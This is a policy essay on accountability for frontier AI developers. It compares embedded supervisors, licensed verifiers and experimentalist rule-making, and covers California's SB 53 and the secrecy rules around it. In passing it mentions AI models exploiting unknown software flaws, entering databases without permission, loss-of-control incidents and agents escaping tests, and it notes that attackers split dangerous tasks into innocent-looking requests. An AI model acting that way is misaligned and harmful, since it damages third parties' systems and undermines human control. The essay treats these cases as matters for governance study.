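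A clearinghouse learns about a problem only after somebody decides to report it, but an evaluator working inside a company could read the logs before then. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company on the same terms as employees. Sam Altman made the same commitment for OpenAI.

Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome the companies' promise of an evaluator but think it falls short of the supervision the companies call it. Amodei had pointed to bank supervisors as a model. A bank can't stop paying its supervisor after an unwelcome finding, because the money comes from the state or a levy. The supervisor can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order, in steps the bank knows in advance, much like the enforcement pyramid. Its strongest powers are to freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise capital.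 An evaluator who has only a desk and the right to publish is closer to an auditor, and may deliver the findings after the training run is over.

Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay the evaluators from a pooled fund. A concern would go to a named senior person at the company, then to its board, then to an outside body, with a deadline at each step. The supervisor could stop a few actions on a published list: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, or running autonomous agents outside a sealed test environment. The person holding this power wouldn't report to the chief executive.

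Developers could create all this by contract before any law did. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite as a precedent the New York clearing house, which supervised its members by agreement before the United States had a central bank. It inspected any bank that was the subject of rumours, published the results, and could suspend or expel a failing bank. But contracts bind only the companies that sign them, and a developer facing an expensive stop might withdraw or move the work abroad. The first to sign would also risk slowing down alone. Rosenbacke and colleagues would therefore have the stops on training and release take effect only after an agreed number of developers had signed, and they expect durable oversight to need legislation.

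The outside body is the least finished part of the plan. Its draft terms call for five to seven members on fixed three-year terms, with no seat for any developer or fund it judges. No contributor may provide more than 20 per cent of the money, so it needs at least five contributors. Under the terms, the body judges companies' published answers about who holds control, and is neither a regulator nor an evaluator of models. Yet it sits at the top of the escalation ladder, and only it could extend an emergency stop. To decide whether a half-trained model should stay switched off, it would need technical staff, which the draft doesn't mention. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies adopting such reviews.

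Neither company seems to have gone much beyond its promise. Rosenbacke and colleagues wrote in October that, as far as they could see, no developer had said who outside the company could stop anything. There appears to be no public record since then of embedded evaluators starting work at Anthropic or OpenAI, or of the terms of that work. The audits in the White House Accord, which both companies signed, are also voluntary.

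### Verifiers with a government licence

Companies could instead choose their overseer from a list that the government controls. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the results they want, license several private regulators able to achieve them, and require every developer to hire one. They hope competition will attract investors and engineers to developing better ways to test AI. They doubt that governments can do this themselves, and they don't want industry to set standards that involve political choices. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which would have to hire one of these regulators.

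Their main example is the risk that a frontier model helps someone make a biological weapon. A government would appoint experts to license red-teaming companies whose work justified "high confidence" that a model was safe from such misuse. The experts would keep re-examining the licensees and could suspend or revoke the licence of any whose work fell short. Developers could switch to a cheaper or more convenient regulator, but in theory not to a more lenient one, because every licensee would have to meet the same public goal.

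This approach depends on the government being able to tell whether a regulator has met the goal. For driverless cars, it can count accidents. But a year without a biological attack is very weak evidence that a red-teaming company did its job, so experts would have to judge the company's methods, which requires much of the expertise that the government is short of.

Another problem is that frontier AI has only a handful of developers. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could watch five or ten private regulators instead of, say, 1,000 AI companies, but in frontier AI it might end up watching as many regulators as companies. They acknowledge that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies made a particular kind of AI.

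Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a similar but voluntary system. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for injury or damage) when a customer misused their model. They would lose this protection if they were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The protection wouldn't cover a developer's own use of a model, so the victims of an agent that escaped from an internal test could still sue.

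Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators don't pay for frauds that callers commit, and thinks judges and juries would set erratic safety standards. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, Ball would let the commission revoke that certifier's licence, which would end the protection of every company it had certified. The threat of revocation would give careful developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but revocation would also hurt clients that had done nothing wrong, so the commission might hesitate to use it. Ball calls it a blunt instrument for serious misconduct, and the proposal has few milder penalties for a certifier that is only slightly lax.

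California legislators introduced bills along both lines in 2025. SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection in injury and damage suits. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, backed the bill. AB 1405 would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. Neither bill had become law when California enacted SB 53 that September.

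Illinois went further by requiring the developers its law covers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. The value of these audits depends on whether the auditor can afford to displease the client. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts, and that both firms collapsed.

| | Clearinghouse | Supervisor inside the firm | Licensed verifier |
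|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Probably taxpayers; Mehta sets no budget | Developers and large investors, through a pooled fund | The developer |
| Who appoints | Government | An outside body without developers, under Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan | The developer, from a list the government licenses |
| What it sees | Standard reports with supporting evidence, but not model weights or user data | Whatever an employee can see | Whatever the licence and contract require; an annual audit under Ball's plan |
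| What it must pass on | Reports to the defender groups, and extreme cases to the National Security Council | Unresolved concerns to the board, then the outside body | Enough evidence for the government to judge its work |
| Can it stop anything? | Not in the voluntary pilot | Yes, a few listed actions | It can impose requirements under Hadfield and Clark's plan, or withdraw certification under Ball's |

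### The Boeing 737 MAX

American aviation shows the risk of relying on checkers who depend on the company they check. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees do some of the checking on its behalf. Boeing chose and paid these employees, but they were supposed to put the FAA's interests first.

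In 2017 the FAA approved the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated, and had judged the result catastrophic. Several employees who worked on the FAA's behalf knew about the test but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, about two in five respondents had perceived potential pressure from the company. FAA managers also sided with Boeing when the agency's own specialists wanted better protection for the aircraft's rudder cables.

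It was also hard to hold anyone responsible. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. Prosecutors charged one of them, whose lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about an important change to the software. A jury acquitted him in 2022. This is the problem of many hands that Bovens described, with responsibility also shared by an intermediary between the company and the state.

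The embedded evaluators promised in September 2026 are most exposed to the same failure if their host company pays them and can end their contract. A pooled fund would remove the most obvious pressure, but not friendships or the hope of a better-paid job at the company, so Rosenbacke and colleagues also want a waiting period before a supervisor can take a job there. They propose recording and reviewing decisions not to intervene, along with every limit the company places on the supervisor's access. Congress took a similar approach after the crashes, with a law in December 2020 that required the FAA to approve the manufacturer's representatives itself and introduced penalties for managers who pressured them.

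A licensed verifier's weak point is that its clients can move to another verifier. Hadfield and Clark emphasise a different cause in the 737 MAX case: the FAA's oversight was badly underfunded, as government inspectors had reported repeatedly before the crashes. They also cite the credit-rating agencies that failed in 2008 without formal government oversight. Their proposed safeguards include limits on any one regulator's share of the market, rules that make switching easy, and a credible threat to withdraw licences. They also expect rival regulators to expose cheats. Easier switching, however, would also help a developer leave a strict regulator. Ball would make certifiers' staff sell their shares in AI companies, keep people who recently worked in the industry off certifiers' boards, and cap the proportion of staff with industry experience.

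All of these safeguards need a government that oversees the independent bodies. Hadfield and Clark say their model can't make up for a lack of political will.

A clearinghouse would not depend directly on one company's money, but a developer could still leave out its worst test result, as Boeing's representatives did. Mehta would also let independent researchers report through secure channels, and would hire specialists able to check companies' claims. Officials would have to disclose private meetings with developers and wait before taking jobs with them.

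Mehta also worries that state officials with a file on every developer's weaknesses might use it to spy on the companies, force them to help intelligence services, or punish those that fell out of political favour. The proposed safeguards include penalties for using reports for any purpose other than safety, a board with seats for developers and civil society, and a requirement that legislators renew the scheme periodically. Mehta thinks these would reduce the danger but not remove it.

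Any of these bodies would make it harder to decide who is to blame. Suppose Halden had held a certificate under Ball's system when an attacker used its model to shut down the water plant. This would count as misuse by a customer, so the plant's owner couldn't win damages from Halden without showing recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. Halden could point to its latest audit. The commission might revoke the certifier's licence, but that wouldn't pay for the repairs. Ball suggests two milder versions. In one, protection ends once the damage passes a threshold, for example $500 million. In the other, certification creates only a presumption of reasonable care that the victim can challenge, which would let a court examine what Halden knew and when.

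The state would also need a way to act that didn't depend on the intermediary's contract. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes a confidential government register of advanced models. Developers would have to disclose what they know about a model's capabilities and risks, with penalties for fraud or omissions, and commercial customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it. If officials suspended the registration, customers would have to stop using the model. A suspension could have taken Halden's model out of use before the attack, but only if Halden or the intermediary had told officials about the fault.

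## The view that rules should be provisional and revised from pooled reports

Officials have to decide what counts as a safe model before they can suspend a model's registration or revoke an auditor's licence. Nobody is sure how to define one, and a rule written this year may require the wrong tests by next year. Some scholars would therefore treat every rule as a draft. Regulators would use their authority to set a broad goal and make companies take part. Companies would try different ways of reaching the goal and share their results, which everyone would compare before regulators rewrote the rule.

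Charles Sabel, a law professor, and Jonathan Zeitlin, a political scientist, call this experimentalist governance. In *Learning from Difference* (2007), they argued that the European Union already regulated electricity, medicines, food safety and many other things this way, although its treaties didn't describe this approach.

### How the cycle works

Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, define the approach by four steps:

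1. Central and local bodies, together with affected outsiders, provisionally agree on broad goals and on ways to measure progress.
2. The local bodies pursue the goals as they see fit.
3. In return for this freedom, they report regularly and submit to a peer review, which compares their results with those of others who tried different methods.
4. The participants periodically revise the goals, measures and procedures in response to the review.

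The EU's water law of 2000 follows these steps. It replaced seven detailed directives from the 1970s with a duty to bring Europe's waters to "good status" by 2015, and left open much of what "good" meant. Each country manages its own river basins and reports its plans and measurements to the European Commission. National water officials meet in an informal forum to write technical guidance, such as how to score the health of a river, and update it as they learn. The Commission uses these scores to compare countries, and the forum's work has contributed to further laws. Most of Europe's rivers and lakes still missed the 2015 target, so following these steps doesn't guarantee that the goal will be met.

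The theory is meant for situations of "strategic uncertainty", in which the people in charge can't say precisely what they want or how to get it until they have tried. It also works best when no single participant can impose a solution. *Is experimentalist governance self-limiting or self-reinforcing?* (Rangoni and Zeitlin, 2021) mentions an anti-poverty programme, run by the international financial institutions, that had the right procedures on paper. But its officials were convinced they already knew how to reduce poverty, so they had little interest in what poor countries reported. The countries knew this and followed the procedures only for show.

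### Answering to people who know the work

Regulators usually hold a company to account by comparing its conduct with a rule. This is difficult if everyone expects the rule to change, or if the company understands the problem better than the regulator does. Sabel and Zeitlin's alternative is dynamic accountability, under which an actor must justify its choices to peers who faced a similar problem, in light of what those peers achieved. They borrow some of the details from a study of EU administration by Nicolaides and colleagues, who thought officials who have discretion should show how they considered the effects on others, explain their decisions, and be subject to review by the courts and, periodically, by their peers.

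Suppose a fictional developer, Halden, publishes a safety plan and runs every test in it. An ordinary inspector would have no complaints. A peer reviewer would ask why Halden doesn't test whether an attacker can split a dangerous task into innocent-looking requests, when two of its rivals do. Halden might have a good answer, such as a safeguard that blocks these attacks more reliably, which the rivals could then copy. Otherwise, the reviewer would expect Halden to add the test.

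This would improve discussion, the second of Bovens's three steps, because the people asking the questions would understand the answers. It wouldn't provide the third step, consequences.

### A fallback that everybody fears

Sabel and Zeitlin concede that peer review can fail if nothing enforces it. Participants may ignore the recommendations, take part only for show, or manipulate their figures. Their main remedy is the penalty default, a harsh fallback that makes cooperation the better option.

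Ian Ayres, who later co-wrote *Responsive Regulation*, developed the idea for contract law with Robert Gertner in 1989. Suppose a factory hires a courier to deliver a spare part. A day's delay would cost most customers $200, but this factory has stopped production and would lose $100,000. If the courier must pay for any loss, the factory has no reason to mention the stoppage. If the courier must pay only for losses it could foresee, the factory will mention it, and the two can agree on faster service at a higher price. The second rule draws out information that only customers have, because those who keep quiet can't recover losses the courier couldn't foresee.

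In regulation, the fallback is usually an official measure that all the participants would dislike. At the Florence energy forum, the Commission occasionally reminded members that it could use competition law against them instead. They feared this because a competition case might settle one dispute unpredictably and leave the rest of the market's rules unwritten.

Héritier and Lehmkuhl used the same forum as evidence for the shadow of hierarchy. Sabel and Zeitlin object that this shadow requires a government that could do the job itself if talks failed, and the Commission couldn't have written workable rules for Europe's grids on its own. In their view, the threat worked because the official solution would have been so bad. Rangoni's later book, *Experimentalist Governance*, treats the two kinds of threat as often complementary. Frontier AI looks closer to Sabel and Zeitlin's description.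 No regulator could write detailed safety procedures for Halden's next model, but Brussels could order the model off the market.

This idea is in some tension with the enforcement pyramid, which assumes that a regulator with only one drastic sanction will rarely use it. But a default in contract law applies automatically if the parties say nothing, whereas an official has to decide to carry out a threat. An AI law could also work automatically, for example by letting a model's registration lapse unless its developer had completed that year's peer review. Officials would then have to act to keep the model on the market, which is easier than removing it.

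### Electricity across borders

The Florence forum also went through the whole cycle, which Rangoni and Zeitlin traced through official papers and 25 interviews. The cables that carry electricity across European borders often can't carry as much as traders want to send. In the late 1990s most countries rationed the capacity by methods such as first come, first served, or gave priority to long-term contracts, which favoured the old monopolies. Germany, France and Italy were reluctant to change. After the forum's members had compared methods, including new auctions on the border between France and Spain, even the German government and companies agreed to auction the capacity. A 2003 law made this binding and required the Commission to report on the results within three years.

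The next disagreement was over what to auction. Most countries sold cable space separately from the electricity. Spain and the Nordic countries sold the two together. Joint auctions were better in theory but seemed to require a single power exchange, and the national exchanges feared this would put them out of business. The Commission organised voluntary trials in several regions. By 2007 most regions were moving to joint auctions, and the association of electricity generators had publicly changed its position.

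The regions then had to link their auctions. Germany wanted a central calculation of how much electricity would cross each border, with national exchanges still setting the prices. The Nordic countries wanted one algorithm to calculate both. A link between Germany and Denmark tried the German method, but two attempts to launch it failed, and it then produced results that made no economic sense. In 2009 the forum endorsed the single algorithm, which also let the national exchanges survive. The EU's agency for energy regulators estimates that better use of the cables has brought benefits of about €1 billion a year. The agency helped to run the system, so it has a stake in that estimate, but everyone could see that the German-Danish trial had failed. A 2015 regulation made the single algorithm mandatory and requires a review of it every two years.

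Burkhard Eberlein, who studied the forum's earlier work on pricing, drew a less favourable conclusion. He thought experiments matter most at the beginning, when nobody understands the problem. Once people understand it, they can see who will win and lose, and governments rely more on fixed rules and enforcement. Rangoni and Zeitlin reply that the pricing rules also contained review clauses, which the regulators' agency used in 2013 to recommend a new framework. The Commission hasn't acted on that recommendation, in their view because the existing system works reasonably well.

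Zeitlin was testing his own theory, and Rangoni's earlier research supports it less clearly. Rangoni (2016), in *Uncertainty and Experimentalist Policymaking in Internal Market Regulation by the European Commission*, compared electricity with gas. He classified the Commission's work from the mid-2000s as experimentalist for crowded electricity cables and hierarchical for electricity pricing, and the reverse for gas. But the 2021 article finds that experimentalism in electricity pricing never declined. The difference may depend on whether a review clause is enough to count as experimentalism, or whether officials must actually try out and compare alternatives. Rangoni (2017), in *Architecture and policy-making*, concluded that officials can use the same procedures in a more experimentalist or a more hierarchical way, and that uncertainty rises and falls in cycles.

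This research is better at explaining when officials choose each approach than which approach gets better results. For example, nobody knows what the cables would have earned if the Commission had imposed a method in 1999. The research also suggests that a law with an annual review clause may never produce an experiment.

### California's partial version

California adopted a similar approach after rejecting a stricter one. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits, a shutdown mechanism and liability for catastrophic harm. He then asked a group of researchers for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended policies that would generate evidence about frontier AI, because the available evidence was limited and later laws would need more of it. Under its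 "trust but verify" approach, companies would publish information about their models according to clear standards set by policymakers. Outside evaluators and protected whistleblowers would help check this information, and incident reports would show what went wrong after release. The state would adjust the thresholds for these duties as the technology changed, and replace the measures used to set them if necessary.

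The group took no position on any particular bill, but it warned that early design choices tend to last because they shape later ones. This is a good reason to draft carefully, and a problem for anyone who expects to correct the draft easily.

Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, reports that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, revised SB 53 to follow the group's recommendations more closely. The result contains parts of the experimentalist cycle:

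| Part of the cycle | What California has | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared goals and measures | A goal, the prevention of catastrophic harm | A common way to measure each developer's progress |
| Local discretion | Large developers write their own safety frameworks | A minimum standard |
| Reporting and peer comparison | Incident reports and regular summaries of risks from in-house models | Anyone with the task of comparing developers and asking them to explain the differences |
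| Revision | Yearly recommendations from the state's Department of Technology | A way to change key definitions without a new law |
| Penalty default | Fines of up to $1 million | A fallback that developers would fear more than being candid |

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have made revision easier. It let the Attorney General change the law's definitions directly, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Under the final version, the Department of Technology recommends changes, which take effect only if the Legislature adopts them.

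The first assessment, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), was published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench bad policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Some of these risks were documented in the year after SB 53 passed, when models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step, but recommends that California build its capacity to evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI systems that could fully automate AI research. It leaves some basic questions open, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be, and how officials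 should sort the incident information they receive.

These gaps are substantial, especially as some of the people describing them helped design the approach. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both reports. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the first and contributed to the second, has since joined Anthropic. Another contributor now works at the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports.

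By then the state was already reviewing the law, as Newsom had given a group of experts two months from 18 September to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (Random Lengths News, 2026) reports that he asked them to consider adding loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack to the definition of a critical safety incident. He also ordered agencies to speed up two newly signed laws, SB 813 on independent verifiers and AB 1405 on AI auditors.

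The recommendations, published on 18 November, rely much more on command. The state would set baseline standards rather than leave them to companies, and require independent testing throughout a model's development and use. It would widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap the development of models that design their own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

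Supporters of experimentalism could point out that California began to review SB 53 within a year of enacting it. The changes are still only proposals, though, and pooled reports contributed little to them. State officials had interpreted SB 53 as not covering the Hugging Face attack, so the incident that did most to prompt the review was not clearly reportable under the law. The state also did not compare developers' safety frameworks to learn which worked best. It responded to public alarm, and some of the new proposals resemble the audits and shutdown mechanism that Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

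A shutdown power and a cap on self-improving models might become the missing penalty default, but only if developers knew that sharing information and accepting comparison would spare them these harsher measures. The proposals don't yet include that exemption.

### Comparing a handful of rivals

The EU can compare 27 countries, but only a few companies train frontier models. Serious incidents are also rare, which makes ranking developers by incidents unreliable. Suppose two equally safe developers each average one serious incident a year. If the incidents are independent, there is about a two-in-three chance that one developer will have at least twice as many as the other in a given year. A regulator could easily reward or punish developers for differences that are due to chance.

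One reply is to count near misses as well. If each developer averaged 20 a year, the chance of such a lopsided result would fall to about one in 20, assuming both reported everything. Reviewers could also compare methods instead of companies, since each developer has several models and many safeguards. The German-Danish trial showed that one clear failure can settle an argument. But a bad method shows up in electricity prices within hours or days, while a weak safeguard may look fine until somebody attacks it.

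Competition is a more serious obstacle. Sabel and Zeitlin acknowledge that a single powerful participant may be able to veto others' solutions even when it can't impose its own. A leading developer could do this by refusing to join or by disputing every common measure. It might also worry that peer reviewers from rival companies would learn its training methods. Europe's electricity companies reached agreement with billions of euros at stake, but the Commission organised their meetings and could threaten the companies. Much of what they needed to compare was also already visible in the market.

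California's new verifiers could solve part of this problem by comparing developers without showing one company's files to another. The reviewers would no longer be peers in the strict sense, but they would need to understand the work almost as well as peers do. They would also have to use the same tests, because nobody could compare reports based on different methods.

Speed is another problem. Europe took more than a decade to move from its first agreement on auctions to the 2015 regulation, while frontier developers release new models every few months. Even an annual review of SB 53 is slow if each change needs a new law. An ordinary California statute passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, though the Legislature can make urgent laws effective at once. Defenders of the cycle would put less detail in the statute and more in guidance that officials can quickly rewrite, as Europe's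 water officials do. They would also start a review when something went wrong, without waiting for the annual one. The EU's energy regulators already plan to consider changes to their network rules as the need arises.

Faster reviews don't help if the first mistake is disastrous. The German-Danish trial wasted some money and embarrassed its sponsors, but the damage didn't last. Bommasani and colleagues warn that harm from powerful AI could in some cases be irreversible, so a state can't simply let developers try several ways of containing a dangerous model and see which one fails. Defenders of provisional rules can answer that nuclear power and aviation also learn from local experience, largely by studying faults before they cause a disaster, but both industries have mandatory safety standards that an operator can't set aside for an experiment.

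A minimum standard would also help address the complaint that developers can pass a test they wrote themselves. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described SB 53 as a fairly light and flexible law that lets companies fill in the details as they work out best practices. That is reasonable while nobody knows what the best practices are, but it encourages vague frameworks, because ambitious promises expose a developer to more legal risk if it breaks them.

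Under the full cycle, Halden would still write its own plan, but it would have to explain why that plan was less demanding than its rivals'. If most developers adopted a test and it exposed real faults, the state could add the test to the minimum at the next revision. Under California's recommendations, the state would write the minimum itself, which would put one in place sooner. That minimum could soon be as out of date as any other rule unless the state also compares what developers learn from meeting it.

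## The view that confidential exchange shuts out the public

If California's verifiers compare what developers learn, they will use files that few other people are allowed to see. Nuclear peer reviewers, the Frontier Model Forum and the AI testing institutes also work in confidence, because companies would probably tell them less in public. Critics think this benefit doesn't justify shutting out the public. An official in such an exchange may face hard questions every week from colleagues abroad and company engineers, but voters and other members of the public can't ask any because they don't know what the official knows.

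### Why networks can weaken democratic control

Papadopoulos's *Accountability and Multi-level Governance* (2010) gives the best-known version of this argument. It discusses European policy networks, in which officials from several levels of government work with companies, experts and campaign groups. Papadopoulos accepted that governments probably need such networks to make policy efficiently, but he thought they weaken democratic accountability, by which he meant voters' power to re-elect or remove a government. He attributed this to four features of the networks.

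The first is low visibility. Few citizens know that the networks exist, and members often keep their dealings informal because it makes compromise easier. Adding members makes a network more representative but makes it even harder to tell who is responsible for its decisions. Publishing more information doesn't by itself bring consequences, and Papadopoulos didn't expect journalists to fill the gap, because routine policy work seldom interests them and takes expertise to follow.

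Networks are also separate from representative institutions. Parliament has less of a role in making law when a network prepares decisions, and less control over the results when a network carries them out. Officials usually choose the members and frame the agenda. They answer to ministers, who answer to voters, but Papadopoulos considered this chain so long that the voters' control is fictitious. Parliaments can still overrule a network, though he doubted that they have the time or knowledge to make the threat credible. This is a problem for anyone who relies on the shadow of hierarchy to keep AI developers honest.

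The third problem is selective membership. Elected politicians seldom sit at the centre of a network. Of the other members, experts answer to their profession, companies to their shareholders, and campaign groups to their donors and sometimes their members, rather than to the public. A group that speaks for accident victims usually has no mandate from them, and they can't dismiss it if it does the job badly. Members also have a reason to keep others out if membership brings benefits, such as warnings about faults in AI models.

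Finally, multiple levels of government shut the public out further. An official who negotiates with other governments has to satisfy both them and the public at home. The other governments can see what the official does, but the public mostly can't. If the public complains, the official can say that the other governments insisted.

Members may therefore answer more to one another and less to citizens. A network can shame an unreliable member, stop trusting it or expel it. If a tester at a government institute reveals a developer's secret, the developer could withhold its next model, and foreign institutes might stop sharing results. But if the same tester says nothing about a fault that a company has left unrepaired, no member of parliament will ask why, because none of them has heard of it. Papadopoulos called this a paradox of more accountability but less democracy. He thought peer pressure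 could serve the common good only where a network includes weaker interests and people who disagree with its direction. Otherwise its members may just confirm one another's opinions.

The argument is hard to test. Papadopoulos worked from existing literature rather than new data. More than a decade later, van Osch wrote in *Accountability in transgovernmental networks* (2022) that the debate about networks of national regulators was still mostly theoretical, and that it was unclear whether these networks had an accountability deficit at all.

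Elections are also an imprecise way to hold governments to account, with or without networks. Steffek (2008) points out in *Public Accountability and the Public Sphere of International Governance* that citizens choose between a few parties on dozens of issues at once, so they can't punish a government for one decision they dislike. He puts more hope in public debate, with the press and civil society acting as watchdogs. He also objects to replacing "citizens" with "stakeholders", since somebody then has to decide who counts as one. Steffek found evidence that public pressure across borders can work in cases of massive maladministration. California's review of SB 53 after the incidents of 2026 fits that pattern. But such pressure comes after the damage, and it doesn't address near misses that outsiders haven't heard about.

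### Several audiences, incompatible demands

Even a regulator that wants to answer to everyone may be unable to. *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (Black, 2008) examined regimes in which the state is only one source of authority among several, or plays no role. Its examples were mostly international bodies such as the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for sustainable forestry. Such bodies often can't force anyone to comply, so they depend on people accepting their right to set rules.

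A regulator's audiences disagree about what would earn their acceptance. Companies often want a board made up of industry representatives and technical experts, while campaigners and governments want a much wider membership. Some want fair and careful procedures, and others want quick decisions. Black calls this a legitimacy dilemma because whatever the regulator does to satisfy one audience loses it the support of another. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, repeatedly changed its membership and procedures in response to its critics. According to the political scientist Jonathan Koppell, whom Black cites, it ended up with little support from any of them. He called its condition "multiple accountability disorder".

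Regulators can also decide not to respond to some groups. Black notes that an organisation may ignore consumers, poorer countries or human rights groups because it thinks it needs other people's approval more. It can't ignore everyone, but it can choose to ignore the groups least able to hurt it.

Britain's AI Security Institute could easily have to choose whom to disappoint. It relies on developers for access to models and on ministers for money. A developer wants the institute to keep its test results confidential, a parliamentary committee may want to know which company failed, and a foreign institute wants enough detail to reproduce the attack. If the institute names a company that ignored a warning, it may lose access to that company's next model. It loses nothing by not sharing the warning with a water company that has never heard of it, at least until an attack occurs.

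Black also doubts that one kind of accountability can replace another. An audit may satisfy people who care about competence and proper use of money, but people who want a democratic say will still not have one. Good audits under the White House Accord would therefore address only part of the public's complaint, even if the auditors found every fault.

### What the rules keep secret

California has unusually explicit secrecy rules. The law itself, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), exempts three types of document from the California Public Records Act, under which anyone can request state records:

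- reports of critical safety incidents sent to the Office of Emergency Services;
- developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house;
- reports from employees under the law's whistleblower provisions.

Only officials with a specific need to know may read the in-house assessments. Members of the public can also report incidents, and the exemption appears to cover their reports too.

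From 1 January 2027, the office must produce an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed. It must review incident reports from developers but can choose not to review those from the public, and the annual report won't include any it leaves unreviewed. The office must also omit anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law prohibits it from including. The report goes to the Legislature and the governor. SB 53 doesn't expressly require the office to publish the report, but doesn't list it among the exempt documents either, so a journalist should be able to request a copy. The Attorney General must produce a similar report about whistleblowers.

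Anonymity won't protect companies much when there are so few of them. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) named xAI and OpenAI as the only publicly known frontier developers under the law in late January 2026. If there were still only two, and the state reported one incident without naming the company, the other company would know whose it was. The state could protect the company by disclosing less, but legislators would then learn less too.

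SB 53 does make developers publish some things themselves, including large developers' safety frameworks and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments for new models. A developer may remove text to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore usually see that something is missing from these documents, but they get no such indication with incident reports.

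In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain. They must protect, in particular, intellectual property and trade secrets, including source code; the effective application of the Act, especially inspections, investigations and audits; public and national security; criminal and administrative proceedings; and classified information. The trade-secret clause exempts disclosures that EU trade-secret law permits, for example to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. Article 55 applies these rules to information reported by providers of models with systemic risk, including information about serious incidents.

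EU citizens and residents can request documents from the Commission under a 2001 regulation. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. Requesters can challenge a refusal in court, but they have to do so without having read the document. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice also publish summaries of their safety documents, but only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

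Outsiders know less about the federal testing agreements in the United States. NIST's August 2024 announcement described the access that OpenAI and Anthropic would give, but not the full terms of the contracts. The American and British institutes later published results from their joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The Freedom of Information Act applies to NIST, but its exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information probably covers much of what a developer hands over. The National Security Agency, which is supposed to receive voluntary reports of control incidents, has a further exemption for information about its own activities. No auditor's report under the White House Accord appears to be public, and no known term of the Accord requires the companies to publish one.

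The general records laws of New York and Illinois let officials withhold commercial information whose release would harm a company's competitive position, regardless of what the two states' AI laws add. Britain's Freedom of Information Act covers the AI Security Institute, which is part of a government department, but the Act has exemptions for confidential information, commercial interests and national security. The Frontier Model Forum is a private body, so it doesn't have to answer public records requests.

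### Who can find out what

The people outside the exchange have different powers, and some are far from helpless:

| Group | What it can learn | Whom it can question | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislatures | Summary figures in California; individual reports if officials forward them | Officials and executives, at hearings | Laws and budgets |
| Courts | Evidence that the parties offer or a judge orders them to produce | The parties and their witnesses | Compensation, penalties and official decisions, once somebody sues |
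| Harmed third parties | Damage to their own systems; details if the developer volunteers them | Regulators, by complaint; the developer, through a lawsuit | Little without a regulator or court |
| Researchers and the press | Published safety documents, their own tests, leaks | Anyone willing to answer | Public opinion and the political agenda |
| People in countries outside the exchange | Whatever anyone publishes | Their own government | Very little at the developer |

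Legislatures have the most formal power, but they have to know what to ask about. SB 53 gives California's legislators no right to demand an incident report that officials choose not to forward. Incidents that developers report only under a federal standard may be missing even from the annual figures. The European Parliament has no seat on the AI Board. Its members can question the Commission, but the Commission can cite confidentiality when it answers.

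Courts can order the production of records that secrecy rules keep from everyone else. Despite SB 53's exemption, an injured person in an ordinary lawsuit can still ask a judge to make a developer produce its own records. But only the Attorney General can sue for the penalties in SB 53, and an injured person needs some reason to suspect the developer before suing. If the parties then settle in private, the public learns nothing from the case.

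A new EU directive on product liability will soon give European claimants a better tool. It covers software, including AI, put on the market after 9 December 2026. Once a claimant has shown that a claim is plausible, a judge can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, although the company can try to rebut this. Only individuals can claim, so someone who fell ill after the attack on the water plant could use the directive against Halden, the fictional developer in the earlier example, but the company that runs the plant could not.

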